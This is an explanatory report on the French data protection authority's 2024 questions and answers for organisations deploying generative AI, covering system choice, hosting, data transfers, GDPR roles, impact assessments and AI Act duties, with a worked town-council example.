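# The CNIL's 2024 questions and answers on using generative AI systems

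## What the CNIL published and whom it addresses

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. On 18 July 2024 it published ten questions and answers on generative AI, meaning software, such as chatbots, that produces text, images, computer code or sound on request. They are written for organisations that want to use these systems, not for the companies that build them. The answers first explain what the systems are good for, then cover how to choose one, run it safely, train staff and comply with the law.

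The CNIL is an independent public body created by a law of 6 January 1978 on computing and civil liberties. Much of its work is now based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Personal data means any information about a person who could be identified. A name, a phone number or a voice is enough to identify someone, and the CNIL (2026) gives the example of a woman who can be identified by the combination of her address, her date of birth and her membership of an association. The authority answers the public's complaints, advises companies and the government, studies new technology, and carries out inspections that can lead to fines. It had 303 staff in 2025. Its AI department, set up in 2023, has six people, according to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

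### The two pages of July 2024

The CNIL put two pages online that day. The shorter one, *How to Deploy Generative AI* (2024), condenses the advice into six recommendations. An organisation should start from a concrete need instead of acquiring a system and then looking for a use for it. It should list the uses it allows and forbids, know the system's limits, choose a robust system and a secure way of running it, and train the staff who will use it. From the outset, it should also involve everyone with a stake, including managers, the heads of IT and security, and the data protection officer (DPO), who advises an organisation on the GDPR and monitors compliance.

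In the full text the CNIL (2024) answers ten questions:

1. What are the benefits of generative AI?
2. What are its limits and risks?
3. What approaches are available, from ready-made models to fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)?
4. How should an organisation choose a system?
5. Should it run the system on its own equipment ("on-premise"), in the cloud, or through an API, an interface that sends requests to a model on the provider's machines?
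6. How should it introduce and manage the system?
7. How should it train end-users and warn them of the risks?
8. What governance does it need?
9. How can it comply with the GDPR?
10. How can it comply with the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence?

The answers are brief, a few hundred words at most. Most of the practical advice is in the answers to questions 5 to 7. The answer on the GDPR, the CNIL's main field, is shorter than the one on training staff and mostly refers the reader to the CNIL's recommendations for developers.

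Those recommendations are the reason for a separate text. The CNIL launched an AI action plan in May 2023. *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*, a set of slides by Félicien Vallet of the CNIL's AI department, lists the plan's four strands as understanding the technology, guiding organisations, working with the AI sector and auditing systems. The guidance began with development. After a public consultation that drew 43 contributions, the CNIL adopted its first recommendation in April 2024 and announced it in English on 7 June (CNIL, 2024). On 7 February 2025 it added advice on informing people and respecting their rights. On 22 July 2025 it completed the series with sheets on data annotation, secure development and when a trained model itself falls under the GDPR (CNIL, 2025).

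All of that guidance is for designers and developers. *AI system development*, the CNIL's summary of the series, addresses those who find the GDPR hard to apply to training models. Most organisations, such as a law firm or town hall that subscribes to a chatbot, buy their systems and do not train models. The CNIL observes that very few bodies have the resources and skills to train a generative model from scratch. Many organisations that buy their systems had been asking the authority which rules applied to them, and the July 2024 pages were its first answer.

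### The basic terms

Generative AI makes mistakes that look right because of how it produces text. A language model, the component of a chatbot that writes the text, builds its answer piece by piece, each time adding a continuation that is probable given its training data. This process does not include looking up facts. If a clerk asks when the council last raised parking charges, and the vote took place after the model's training ended, the model can still produce a correctly formatted date in a confidently worded sentence, because a date usually comes at that point. Such an error is usually called a hallucination. Many products now search the web or a document store before they answer, which helps with recent facts but does not remove the problem, because the model still composes the final wording.

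A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A provider develops the system or model and supplies it to others. If a town hall gives its clerks a software company's chatbot, the town hall is the deployer, the company is the provider and each clerk is an end-user. The CNIL's English text uses "user" for both deployers and end-users. In question 5 the "user entity" is the organisation, while in question 6 the "users" who need training are its staff, so readers have to work out from context who has which duty.

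The GDPR terms "controller" and "processor" do not correspond exactly to "deployer" and "provider". For example, a lettings agency that uses a hosted chatbot to draft replies to tenants decides why and how to use the tenants' details, so it is the controller and is responsible for that use. A hosting company that handles the messages only on the agency's instructions is a processor. If the company also keeps the messages to improve its own product, it would normally be a controller for that reuse, because it is using them for its own purpose.

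Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, connects a model to a store of documents, such as an employer's staff handbook. The software splits the handbook into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks how much parental leave she can take, the software converts her question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives the model both the question and those passages to answer from. If the leave policy changes, the employer can replace the document without changing the model. The CNIL lists easier updating and better traceability among the method's advantages, and the extra resources and skills it requires among its drawbacks.

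Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. An insurer that wants letters in its house style could fine-tune a model on several thousand of its past letters. This takes a good deal of computing power.

Fine-tuning also changes the organisation's legal position. The July 2024 text covers only deployment and use, and refers anyone who fine-tunes to the CNIL's development recommendations. The CNIL's *AI how-to sheets on building datasets for the design of AI systems* (2024), its reply to the consultation, had already classed fine-tuning as development. Yet one of the six recommendations of July 2024 is to favour "local, secure and specialized (fine-tuned) systems". A firm that buys a system already specialised for its trade can follow that advice and remain an ordinary deployer. The insurer that does the training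 itself becomes, for that stage, a controller under the GDPR and a provider under the AI Act, and has a second, much longer set of documents to read. In question 9, the CNIL also applies the development recommendations to RAG where the document store contains personal data. A staff directory would be enough, so some modest office projects fall partly under those recommendations.

### What legal weight the answers carry

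The ten answers are advice and create no duties. French lawyers would class them as *droit souple*, or soft law. A dispute over an earlier set of 32 CNIL questions and answers, posted in March 2021 and dealing with cookies, best shows what that means. Answer 12 concerned affiliate marketing, in which a shop pays another website for each purchase by a customer who came through its link. The CNIL held that trackers used only to bill for these referrals need the visitor's consent. Two marketing trade associations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the answer. The CNIL replied that nobody could challenge the answer in this way.

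The Conseil d'État (2022) disagreed with the CNIL on that point. A public authority's general guidance is open to challenge if it is likely to have notable effects on people's rights or situation, and the court found that this answer was likely to have such effects. The CNIL won on the substance. The judges held that it may interpret the law through questions and answers on its website and that it had not imposed a general and absolute ban, and they rejected the associations' objections to its reading of the statute.

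By the same reasoning, the CNIL could not use its generative AI answers to create a rule beyond its powers, and a deployer who thinks an answer misstates the GDPR could ask a court to annul it. The court might not hear the case, however, because much of the 2024 text only suggests what "may be appropriate", and judges might well find that such suggestions don't affect anyone's legal situation.

The legal duties behind the CNIL's July 2024 advice are enforceable independently of it, and a deployer who ignored the advice would be penalised only for breaching those duties. If an inspection finds a breach of the GDPR, the CNIL's president can order the organisation to correct it or refer the case to a separately chaired committee that decides on fines. In 2025, across all subjects, not just AI, the CNIL carried out 323 inspections and issued 143 formal notices and 83 sanctions, with fines totalling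 nearly €487 million.

It therefore matters which sentences restate the law. When contributors to the consultation on the development sheets asked how to tell, the CNIL distinguished three grades. "Must" indicates a legal obligation. A recommendation is one way of meeting an obligation, and a controller may choose another if it can justify the choice. A good practice goes beyond what the law requires. The July 2024 questions and answers do not define these grades, but their wording mostly fits them. Questions 1 to 3 are explanatory, and the others can be roughly classified as follows.

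| Question | Obligation ("must", "necessary", "your responsibility") | Recommendation or good practice |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Choosing a system | Check security, relevance, robustness, bias and legal compliance, to a degree that depends on the use | Start from concrete needs |
| 5. Where to run it | Define responsibilities and access to data in the contract with a host; put safeguards around transfers outside the EU | Prefer on-premise for personal data and sensitive documents |
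| 6. Introducing and managing it | Establish the roles of deployer and provider; secure the data | Write an internal policy; train end-users; carry out regular checks |
| 7. Training end-users | None | Explain limits and forbidden uses; never reuse outputs as they stand |
| 8. Governance | None | Collect end-users' opinions; consider an ethics committee for very sensitive uses |
| 9. GDPR | Ask the provider whether its system complies | Involve the DPO; carry out an impact assessment where appropriate |
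| 10. AI Act | Be open about the use of AI | None |

The wording does not always show what the law requires. In question 9, the CNIL recommends a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data poses to people. But the GDPR makes a DPIA compulsory where the risk is likely to be high, and the CNIL had written a few months earlier that systems in the AI Act's high-risk class would need one. Similarly, in question 7, the CNIL uses only "should" when it warns against typing personal data into a consumer service, a chatbot that anyone can use on the provider's standard terms, although an employee who does so may put the organisation in breach of the GDPR.

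### French and English wording, and later guidance

The CNIL has not withdrawn the questions and answers. Its *IA* page, the French hub for AI compliance, still listed them in August 2026. The English text online in July 2026 matched that of November 2025 word for word. In it, the CNIL still promises more recommendations "in the coming months" and describes the AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024 in the present tense.

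Readers of only the English version miss some of the emphasis. Vallet's French summary of the advice also has six points, but they differ slightly from the English ones. He treats the system's limits as a criterion for choosing it rather than as a separate point, and adds a point on checking that staff follow the rules, which has no heading of its own on the English page. He also explicitly ranks the ways of running a system, putting local first, then a dedicated cloud server, then an API or consumer service. The English answer to question 5 leads to much the same order, but with several paragraphs of qualifications.

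Two phrases in the English text can mislead. The first is that deployers "must" "supervise" what a recipient outside the EU does with data. The French verb is probably *encadrer*, which Vallet uses for setting rules on staff use and which the English summary translates as "framing". If so, deployers must put legal safeguards in place for the transfer but need not monitor the recipient. The second is the "joint liability agreement" in question 6, which is almost certainly what the GDPR calls an arrangement between joint controllers. Such an arrangement settles who performs which duty, not who pays damages.

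Since July 2024 the CNIL has added guidance for particular groups. France Num, the government's programme for bringing small businesses online, prepared four practical sheets for small firms with the CNIL and the small-business confederation CPME. The third, France Num's *Choisir parmi les solutions d'IA générative et comment les utiliser* (2025), opens with the same advice as the CNIL's own list, to settle what the firm needs before comparing products. By July 2025 the CNIL had prepared two sets of questions and answers for schools, one for teachers and one for data controllers, such as school heads and the ministry. For individuals, the CNIL and South Korea's data protection authority produced a poster of six questions, *IA générative & vie privée* (2026).

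The most substantial addition concerns health care. The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), which certifies French hospitals, had added AI criteria to its certification scheme and set up a working group with the CNIL. The group put a draft guide out for consultation from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (2026) from AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group. By late November the CNIL's website had a page for the guide, *IA en contexte de soins*, for health professionals and organisations that deploy or use AI.

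Guidance on the workplace, where most deployers' questions arise, is missing. In July 2025 the CNIL said it had begun talks with employers, unions and software makers about a framework for AI at work. Its indicative programme for 2026, as reported in Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, included finishing that work, along with guidance on transcription and automated analysis in call centres and video meetings. No workplace guidance appears among the 2026 entries in the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* news list, which ran to 20 November, but the list is in English and would omit a text published only in French.

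## Choosing a system and deciding where to run it

### Starting from the task

Once a deployer has identified a concrete need, the CNIL wants it to weigh the risks of the intended use. The CNIL considers a system that helps staff make decisions about customers, candidates or citizens riskier than a chatbot that helps employees write. An employee can spot and delete a false sentence in a draft, but a job candidate may never learn that the software misread her CV. The CNIL therefore wants stricter requirements for the system, the technical method and how the system is run when it is used for decisions about people.

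The risk can change when a firm puts the same product to a new use. If a firm buys a chatbot for writing letters and the personnel manager later uses it to rank CVs, the firm needs a new assessment.

### Five checks and the evidence for them

The CNIL then lists five things to check, with the depth of each check depending on how sensitive the use is. The provider's documentation is usually the easiest evidence to get. A buyer can also request outside evaluations and, where necessary and feasible, commission one for its own use. The CNIL names few specific documents to ask for, but on security it refers deployers to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and its guide, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024).

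The CNIL wants a tool that refuses malicious, toxic or unlawful requests. ANSSI recommends testing the system before launch with ordinary penetration tests on the servers and databases, code scans, automated attacks on the model, and manual tests by auditors. A buyer can ask which of these the provider carried out, and on which version. For downloaded models, ANSSI recommends file formats such as safetensors, which hold only the model's numbers, and advises forbidding pickle, a format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file.

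A system is relevant if it suits the need at hand. The CNIL suggests favouring systems that limit hallucinations, cite their sources, filter their outputs or were trained on good, specific data. A town hall can't judge from general benchmark scores whether a chatbot can explain its parking rules. It would learn more by collecting fifty real questions with known answers, then counting how many the system gets right and how often the passage it cites supports the answer.

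For robustness, the CNIL advises relying on systems already proven on the same task. A buyer can ask for a reference customer who does similar work and ask which version that customer uses, since a provider can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The buyer can also reword each of the fifty questions to check whether the system still answers well.

On bias, the CNIL is mainly concerned with discrimination caused by training data that lacks diversity. Providers may have test results broken down by group. A deployer can also submit the same file twice, changing only the applicant's name. Suppose it does this with 100 files, and the system gives 12 of them a lower priority under the second name, 2 a higher priority and the rest the same. If the name made no difference, changes would be about equally likely in either direction, and a split at least this uneven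 would occur by chance in less than 2% of such tests.

Legal compliance is the hardest to verify. The CNIL tells buyers to check the licence and any information on the training data, whether the system is proprietary or open source, but little information is often available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an analysis of sixteen notable "open" releases, none of which supplied the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Most are "open-weight" models, which means that anyone may download the parameters but the public is not told what data the models were trained on.

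The CNIL has built a tool, Genmod, that uses public data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to show which models an open-weight model descends from and which ones others have derived from it. The authority launched it in November 2025 and, according to the CNIL's *AI* (2026), released a faster version with an English interface in August 2026. If researchers find that a model has memorised personal data, a deployer can use Genmod to check whether its own model belongs to the same family, but Genmod does not test whether the deployer's model has retained the data. The CNIL and its partners are developing a tool for such tests through a project called PANAME, because existing methods are scattered across academic papers, follow no common standard and need considerable work before a company can use them.

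### Ready-made, connected, retrained or built from scratch

A deployer either uses a ready-made model or trains its own, and can then improve the result with RAG, fine-tuning or both.

A ready-made system costs least. Standing instructions, such as "answer in plain French and keep to one page", can adapt it to a task without special resources or skills, but its answers are hard to trace to a source unless the product also searches documents or the web. RAG costs more, but end-users can open the passage behind an answer. Fine-tuning can improve performance in a specialised field, but it adds computing costs, and nobody can trace a phrase in an answer to the training document it came from. Few organisations can afford to train their own model, but those that do know what data they used.

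The CNIL's comparison leaves out access rights, which may matter most for confidential files. Training combines all the texts into one set of parameters, so the deployer cannot let the personnel office see what came from one file and hide it from everyone else. ANSSI advises assuming that anyone who can use a model could extract its training data, and therefore training it only on material that all its end-users are allowed to see. RAG keeps the documents separate, so if the software supports it, the deployer can set permissions on each one and a search will return only what the person asking is allowed to read.

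The CNIL's preference for fine-tuned systems is risky if a deployer applies it too literally. A model that a supplier has fine-tuned on general legal or medical texts may well be a good choice, but one fine-tuned on an employer's personnel files could reveal their contents to any employee who asks the right question.

### Four ways of running the system

Where the system should run depends mainly on the data that staff will put into it.

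| Way of running it | Data the CNIL considers suitable | Safeguards it asks for | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer service | Non-confidential material only | Accounts on business e-mail addresses; reuse of data by the provider switched off where appropriate | The provider, apart from a few account settings |
| On-premise | Personal data and sensitive or strategic documents | Security measures such as those in the ANSSI guide | The deployer |
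| Hosted cloud | The same data, if a contract protects them | Written terms on responsibility and access; safeguards for transfers outside the EU | Shared between deployer and host, as the contract provides |
| API | As little personal data as possible | Close attention to the contract, especially on transfers | Almost exclusively the provider |

The condition about business e-mail addresses means staff should not open accounts with their private ones. An employer can close a work account when someone leaves and set the same privacy options for everyone. The CNIL also mentions turning off conversation history. Criminals stole the logins of more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023 and resold them, according to ANSSI's *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026). Anyone who buys a login can read any history the account has kept.

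Business subscriptions to hosted chatbots are very common but fit the four categories badly. They come with a negotiated contract, like cloud hosting, but the provider runs the model and can change it, as with an API. A deployer that classed such a subscription as "cloud" would conclude that personal data are acceptable under a good contract, while one that classed it as an "API" would try to keep personal data out. The text does not settle which category applies, so it is more sensible for deployers to ignore the label and ask who can read the data, for how long and for what purpose.

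ANSSI is stricter than the CNIL about tools on the internet. It likens sending text to a public AI service to placing it in the software company's storage. It says that sensitive data, which includes personal data, contracts, financial information and passwords, must "absolutely not" go to services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL or Perplexity, because a customer who doesn't control a service cannot be sure that it keeps data confidential. This objection still applies if the customer switches off reuse of the data.

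Some AI tools also connect to a deployer's e-mail and shared folders. ANSSI recommends that the deployer review these tools' access rights as soon as it activates them and then regularly, for example every month, because an update can change who can see which data.

For systems that the deployer sets up itself, ANSSI recommends hosting that matches the confidentiality of the data. In a public cloud, it recommends a provider with its SecNumCloud qualification if the data are sensitive, the system is critical to the organisation's work or the end-users are not trusted. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model should not also run unrelated applications, since data could leak between them, but several AI models with the same level of sensitivity may share GPUs. ANSSI adds that staff need a way to work without AI when the system fails.

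### Contracts with hosts and transfers outside the EU

A deployer that uses a host needs a contract with it and, where a separate company supplies the AI system, with that company too. The CNIL requires the contract to state who is responsible for what and who may access the data. In practice it would have to settle, among other things:

- who installs security updates;
- whether the host's support staff can read prompts;
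- how long the host keeps them, and how it deletes them;
- whether anyone may reuse them to train a model.

Small companies and local authorities may share infrastructure if they meet the same conditions.

Additional safeguards apply when personal data may leave the EU. According to the CNIL, this can happen when the servers are outside the EU or when a non-European company operates servers inside it, for example when an American company runs a data centre near Paris.

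Transfers of personal data to the United States currently have a legal basis, but it is being challenged in court. On 10 July 2023, the European Commission decided that American organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework protect personal data adequately. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the CNIL's board, lost the case and appealed to the EU's highest court. His appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). More than 3,700 organisations had joined the framework by then.

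A newer objection is based on *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that allows the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the framework against companies. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that EU treaty law requires independent oversight and that the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC's independence 259 times. The EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission in July to review the framework. European Commission and US officials replied in November that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that the ruling does not affect the rules on government access to data. The General Court's judgment came nine months before the ruling, so it cannot resolve this objection.

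For now, a deployer may rely on the framework if its supplier has joined. It would be prudent for the contract to provide another legal basis, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, which the GDPR allows separately. These clauses are a limited fallback because they bind the supplier but not American intelligence agencies, whose access to data was one reason the EU's highest court struck down the framework's two predecessors.

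### Providers subject to non-European law

A lawful transfer basis does not stop a foreign government from ordering a company to hand over data. Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, discussed this before a parliamentary committee of inquiry on 15 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026). She said the most sensitive data, such as health and biometric data, should be on systems not subject to non-European law. She also conceded that the GDPR cannot in itself forbid schools from using American AI tools, though she thought the choice questionable.

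The committee disagreed with Denis about what counts as protection. SecNumCloud is meant to guard against access by foreign governments, and in December 2025 ANSSI granted it to S3NS, a company that uses Google's cloud technology on infrastructure from the French group Thales. Google owns about 5% of S3NS. Sophie-Laurence Roy, chairing the hearing, asked whether that stake might allow the US government to demand the data. Denis answered that the encryption keys are under French control and that the arrangement, though imperfect, improves on what existed before. Her head of technology, Florent Della Valle, said the CNIL has always considered that the qualification reduces the risk of access to an acceptable level, but that no qualification removes every dependence on foreign software and hardware.

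A SecNumCloud provider addresses most of the risk that a foreign authority might read a deployer's files. It helps less with the risk that an American supplier might withdraw its software. For that, the deployer needs a way to move its data and a downloadable model that another host could run. Denis told the committee that European suppliers' customers worry more about losing the service than about what happens to their data, which she regretted.

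French law requires sovereign hosting only for some public bodies. Denis said that article 31 of a law of 21 May 2024 requires it for the most sensitive projects of state administrations. Her description does not cover town councils or private firms. She also criticised the EU's draft certification scheme for cloud services for having no option to require immunity from non-European law.

### How strong is the case for on-premise?

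The CNIL favors local systems on its summary page, but acknowledges in the full text that a hosted system will often be easier, given the cost of setting up and running an on-premise one.

The memory a model needs gives an idea of its cost. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter takes up 140 GB. indepth.dev's *GPU memory, precision, and multi-GPU inference* equates that to two 80 GB data-centre GPUs. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts the total to 35 GB, which fits on one GPU, but loses some precision. The system also needs memory for the text it is processing, and needs more when documents are longer or more people use it at once. A medium-sized organisation could buy and run such a machine.

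The best downloadable models are much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that the Chinese company's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many as a 70-billion-parameter model, so its weights take up about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised chips for such models. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates that the hardware would cost more than 17 million yuan (roughly €2 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. The same article estimates that a small or medium-sized firm would pay between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of yuan a month to use the model through an API. At 50,000 yuan a month, the price of the hardware would cover 28 years of API use.

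Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores on 3 December 2026. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched what the best publicly available closed model had achieved 93 days earlier. For the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. These figures are for the leading models, and a model small enough to fit on a town hall's server will usually be weaker. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 had no official smaller versions when it came out, and that most people who said they were running the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at home had installed one of its reduced versions.

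A local system is not automatically secure either. ANSSI warns in its 2026 threat summary that some models for writing code may be malicious or compromised and can install a back door on the user's machine as soon as they are downloaded. An organisation with one overworked IT technician may protect a server less well than a specialised host would.

Running the system on-premise removes the third party, which is why the CNIL prefers it. That is worth paying for when the files are sensitive, a modest model can do the job and someone competent will maintain the machine. For many other deployers, a downloadable model on a qualified European host is the better compromise, because the deployer chooses the model and can move it elsewhere, while the host maintains the hardware.

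### An illustration: a town council with three uses

A hypothetical town council with two IT staff wants to draft public notices, search its personnel files and sort applications for a local benefit. The choices below apply the CNIL's and ANSSI's advice to this example.

Drafts of notices about roadworks or market days contain nothing confidential, and a clerk reads them before publication. A ready-made consumer chatbot is enough for this work if staff use accounts tied to their work e-mail addresses and switch off data reuse and conversation history. If a planning notice has to name an applicant, the clerk can add the name after copying the draft out of the chatbot.

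Some questions about personnel files need no generative AI. For example, a spreadsheet can show more reliably whose first-aid certificate expires this year. For questions about long documents, such as what the council agreed about an employee's return after illness, RAG is the right method because each answer can be traced to a document and the software can respect existing access rights. The council should not fine-tune a model on the files. Because they contain health information, it should not use public tools or an ordinary API either. One GPU in the town hall could run a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but two technicians would struggle to secure and maintain it alongside their other work. The council would do better to share a SecNumCloud-hosted system with neighbouring towns, with separate document stores and a contract that bars reuse of the data. Before launch, it should test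 the system with questions whose answers the user has no right to see.

Sorting benefit applications is the riskiest of the three uses, because a ranking that nobody can explain could make a family wait longer for money. The CNIL's summary page gives letting the system make decisions as an example of a use that an organisation might prohibit. Systems that help public authorities assess who is eligible for essential benefits are also on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the rules for that list now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Dastra, a French compliance company. The council should therefore not buy a ranking tool. It can handle applications in order of arrival, with urgent cases first under written criteria, and use the hosted system only to list documents that seem to be missing. An officer would check each list before anyone writes to the family. Even this limited use needs a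 trial on past applications, including the test with changed names, because a wrong "incomplete" flag also delays a payment.

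## Settling legal duties and telling people that AI is used

### Who is responsible for personal data

In question 6, the CNIL tells deployers to examine their own role and the provider's, and to sign a contract or a joint arrangement where they need one. Under the GDPR, a role applies to a particular use of data, not to a company as a whole. The controller decides the purpose of that use and its main features, such as whose data it involves, how long the data is kept and who can see it.

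For ordinary prompting, the deployer is usually the controller, like the lettings agency that drafts replies to its tenants. But a payroll bureau that handles employees' details for client companies is their processor if it uses a chatbot only to carry out their instructions. The chatbot's host is then a further processor, and the bureau needs its clients' written authorisation before bringing one in. If the bureau decides to turn the payslips into a salary survey that it sells, it becomes a controller for the survey.

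Joint controllers decide together why and how personal data is processed. For example, an insurer and a software company might agree to build a claims assistant for both to use, based on the insurer's customer conversations. They would have to agree who informs customers and who answers their requests, although a customer could still contact either company. Buying a standard product doesn't normally create this relationship.

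A controller needs a legal basis for the task, a contract with any processor and an entry in its register of data uses. It must also be able to find stored conversations when someone asks for a copy of their data. Even a prompt about roadworks may create a log showing who wrote it and when, and that person's employer is usually the controller of the log.

A deployer that uses RAG on its own files is almost always the controller, because it chooses the documents and who may search them. Holding a file lawfully doesn't allow it to search that file for any purpose. For example, an employer that holds sick notes to pay sick leave can't let managers consult them when deciding promotions. The deployer also has to update the search index when it corrects a file. If an employer corrects a date in a personnel file but leaves the old passages in the index, the chatbot will continue to give the old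 date.

A deployer that fine-tunes a model on personal data is the controller for that training. The insurer that wants letters in its house style has to justify reusing correspondence it wrote to settle claims. A private firm would usually rely on its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains the conditions in its opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, there must be no less intrusive method available, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest.

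The insurer has a less intrusive method, since a model can learn a house style without real names. The EDPB suggests replacing names and e-mail addresses with invented ones where the content doesn't matter. Using letters about injuries is harder to justify, because the GDPR permits the use of health data only under specific exceptions, which don't include legitimate interests. The insurer should leave those letters out. A town council couldn't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks and would need a basis in its public duties.

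### When an impact assessment is compulsory

A DPIA is required when the risk to people is likely to be high. The EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines list nine warning signs, including sensitive data, large-scale use, scoring people, innovative technology, and people who can't easily refuse, such as employees. Two signs are usually enough to require a DPIA.

An agency that drafts a few replies to tenants will probably not need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). An employer that connects a chatbot to personnel files containing medical information will need one, because the data are sensitive and employees can't easily refuse. The insurer's training project would need one if it included thousands of injury letters, but possibly not if it used only routine letters with invented names. Ranking applicants for a benefit clearly requires a DPIA.

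The document has to describe the planned use, show that it is necessary and proportionate, and match each risk with a safeguard. For the personnel chatbot, one risk is that it reveals a colleague's diagnosis when answering an employee's question. The safeguards would be access permissions on each document and tests before launch. The deployer must ask its DPO, if it has one, for advice and consult the CNIL if a high risk remains.

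The AI Act will also require some deployers of high-risk AI systems, including public bodies, to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets them refer to their DPIA or copy its relevant parts instead of repeating the work.

### Checking how a provider trained its model

According to the CNIL, deployers are responsible for asking the provider whether its system complies with the GDPR and with the CNIL's development recommendations. The answer to question 9 does not list what to ask or explain what to do if the reply is vague. For example, a salesperson can write "our product is fully compliant" without telling the buyer anything about the training data.

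The EDPB adopted its opinion on 17 December 2024, five months after the CNIL's answers, and expects deployers to do more than ask a question. Under the opinion, if one company trains a model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and another company deploys it, data protection authorities should consider whether the deployer made an "appropriate assessment" of the model's origins. The deployer should check where the data came from, for example a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found that the training broke the law. The assessment should be more thorough where the deployment poses greater risks to the people whose data went into the model.

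If a model was trained unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model, which could leave the deployer without its tool. If the deployer relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training also counts against it when an authority weighs those interests against people's rights. Filters that stop the model from revealing personal data can help the deployer's case.

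If the model is anonymous, however, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the earlier breach shouldn't make the deployment unlawful. A model is anonymous if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, or getting such data through prompts, is insignificant. The GDPR still applies to personal data that staff type in. The EDPB does not accept a mere claim of anonymity, and *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a legal commentary, warns that adequate documentation may be extremely difficult or too expensive to produce.

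Most deployers can check only part of what matters:

| Question | What a deployer can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Has an authority or court found the training unlawful? | Published decisions and the provider's written answer | Whether an unannounced investigation is under way |
| Where did the data come from? | The provider's public summary of its training content | The individual records, and whether the summary is complete |
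| Does the model reveal personal data? | The provider's test results, and its own trial prompts | Whether a more skilful attack would succeed |
| Can people object or ask for erasure? | The provider's published procedure | Whether erasure affects the model as well as the dataset |

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. For a tool that drafts notices, a dated page recording the answers and a search for adverse decisions seems proportionate. A hospital that wants to use a model on patients' files should ask for the extraction tests and have a specialist read them.

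The EDPB's opinion refers to a deployer that "acquired" the model, which fits a downloaded model better than a chatbot subscription. It doesn't explain how much a subscriber must check when the model's parameters stay on the provider's machines. Subscribers would still be wise to make the basic checks, since they must show that their own use of the data is lawful. The CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) summarises a consultation of AI providers and users that contributed to its July 2025 sheet on when the GDPR applies to a model.

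### Does fine-tuning make a deployer a provider?

The CNIL says a deployer that fine-tunes a system with its own data becomes a provider under the AI Act, "but only for that fine-tuning stage". This is too broad, because the Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems, and fine-tuning alone will rarely make an ordinary firm a provider of a general-purpose model.

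Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for a model in the Act's "systemic risk" class.

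The insurer would be nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes:

- Original model: 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens require about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- Fine-tuning: 5,000 letters of 800 tokens each, read three times, make 12 million tokens and require about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

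The threshold is about 400,000 times the insurer's figure. The insurer would reach it only by training the model on about two billion letters, again with three passes over each. Even the fallback threshold for an ordinary model of unknown size is more than 6,000 times the insurer's figure.

The insurer may still be the provider of an AI *system*. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The insurer could meet that definition if it builds a letter-writing tool around the model and gives it to staff under the company's name. So could a firm that builds the same tool around an unmodified model, because the definition doesn't require fine-tuning.

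A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. A council that turned a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets benefits would take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Anyone planning such a change should first check the terms for that exclusion.

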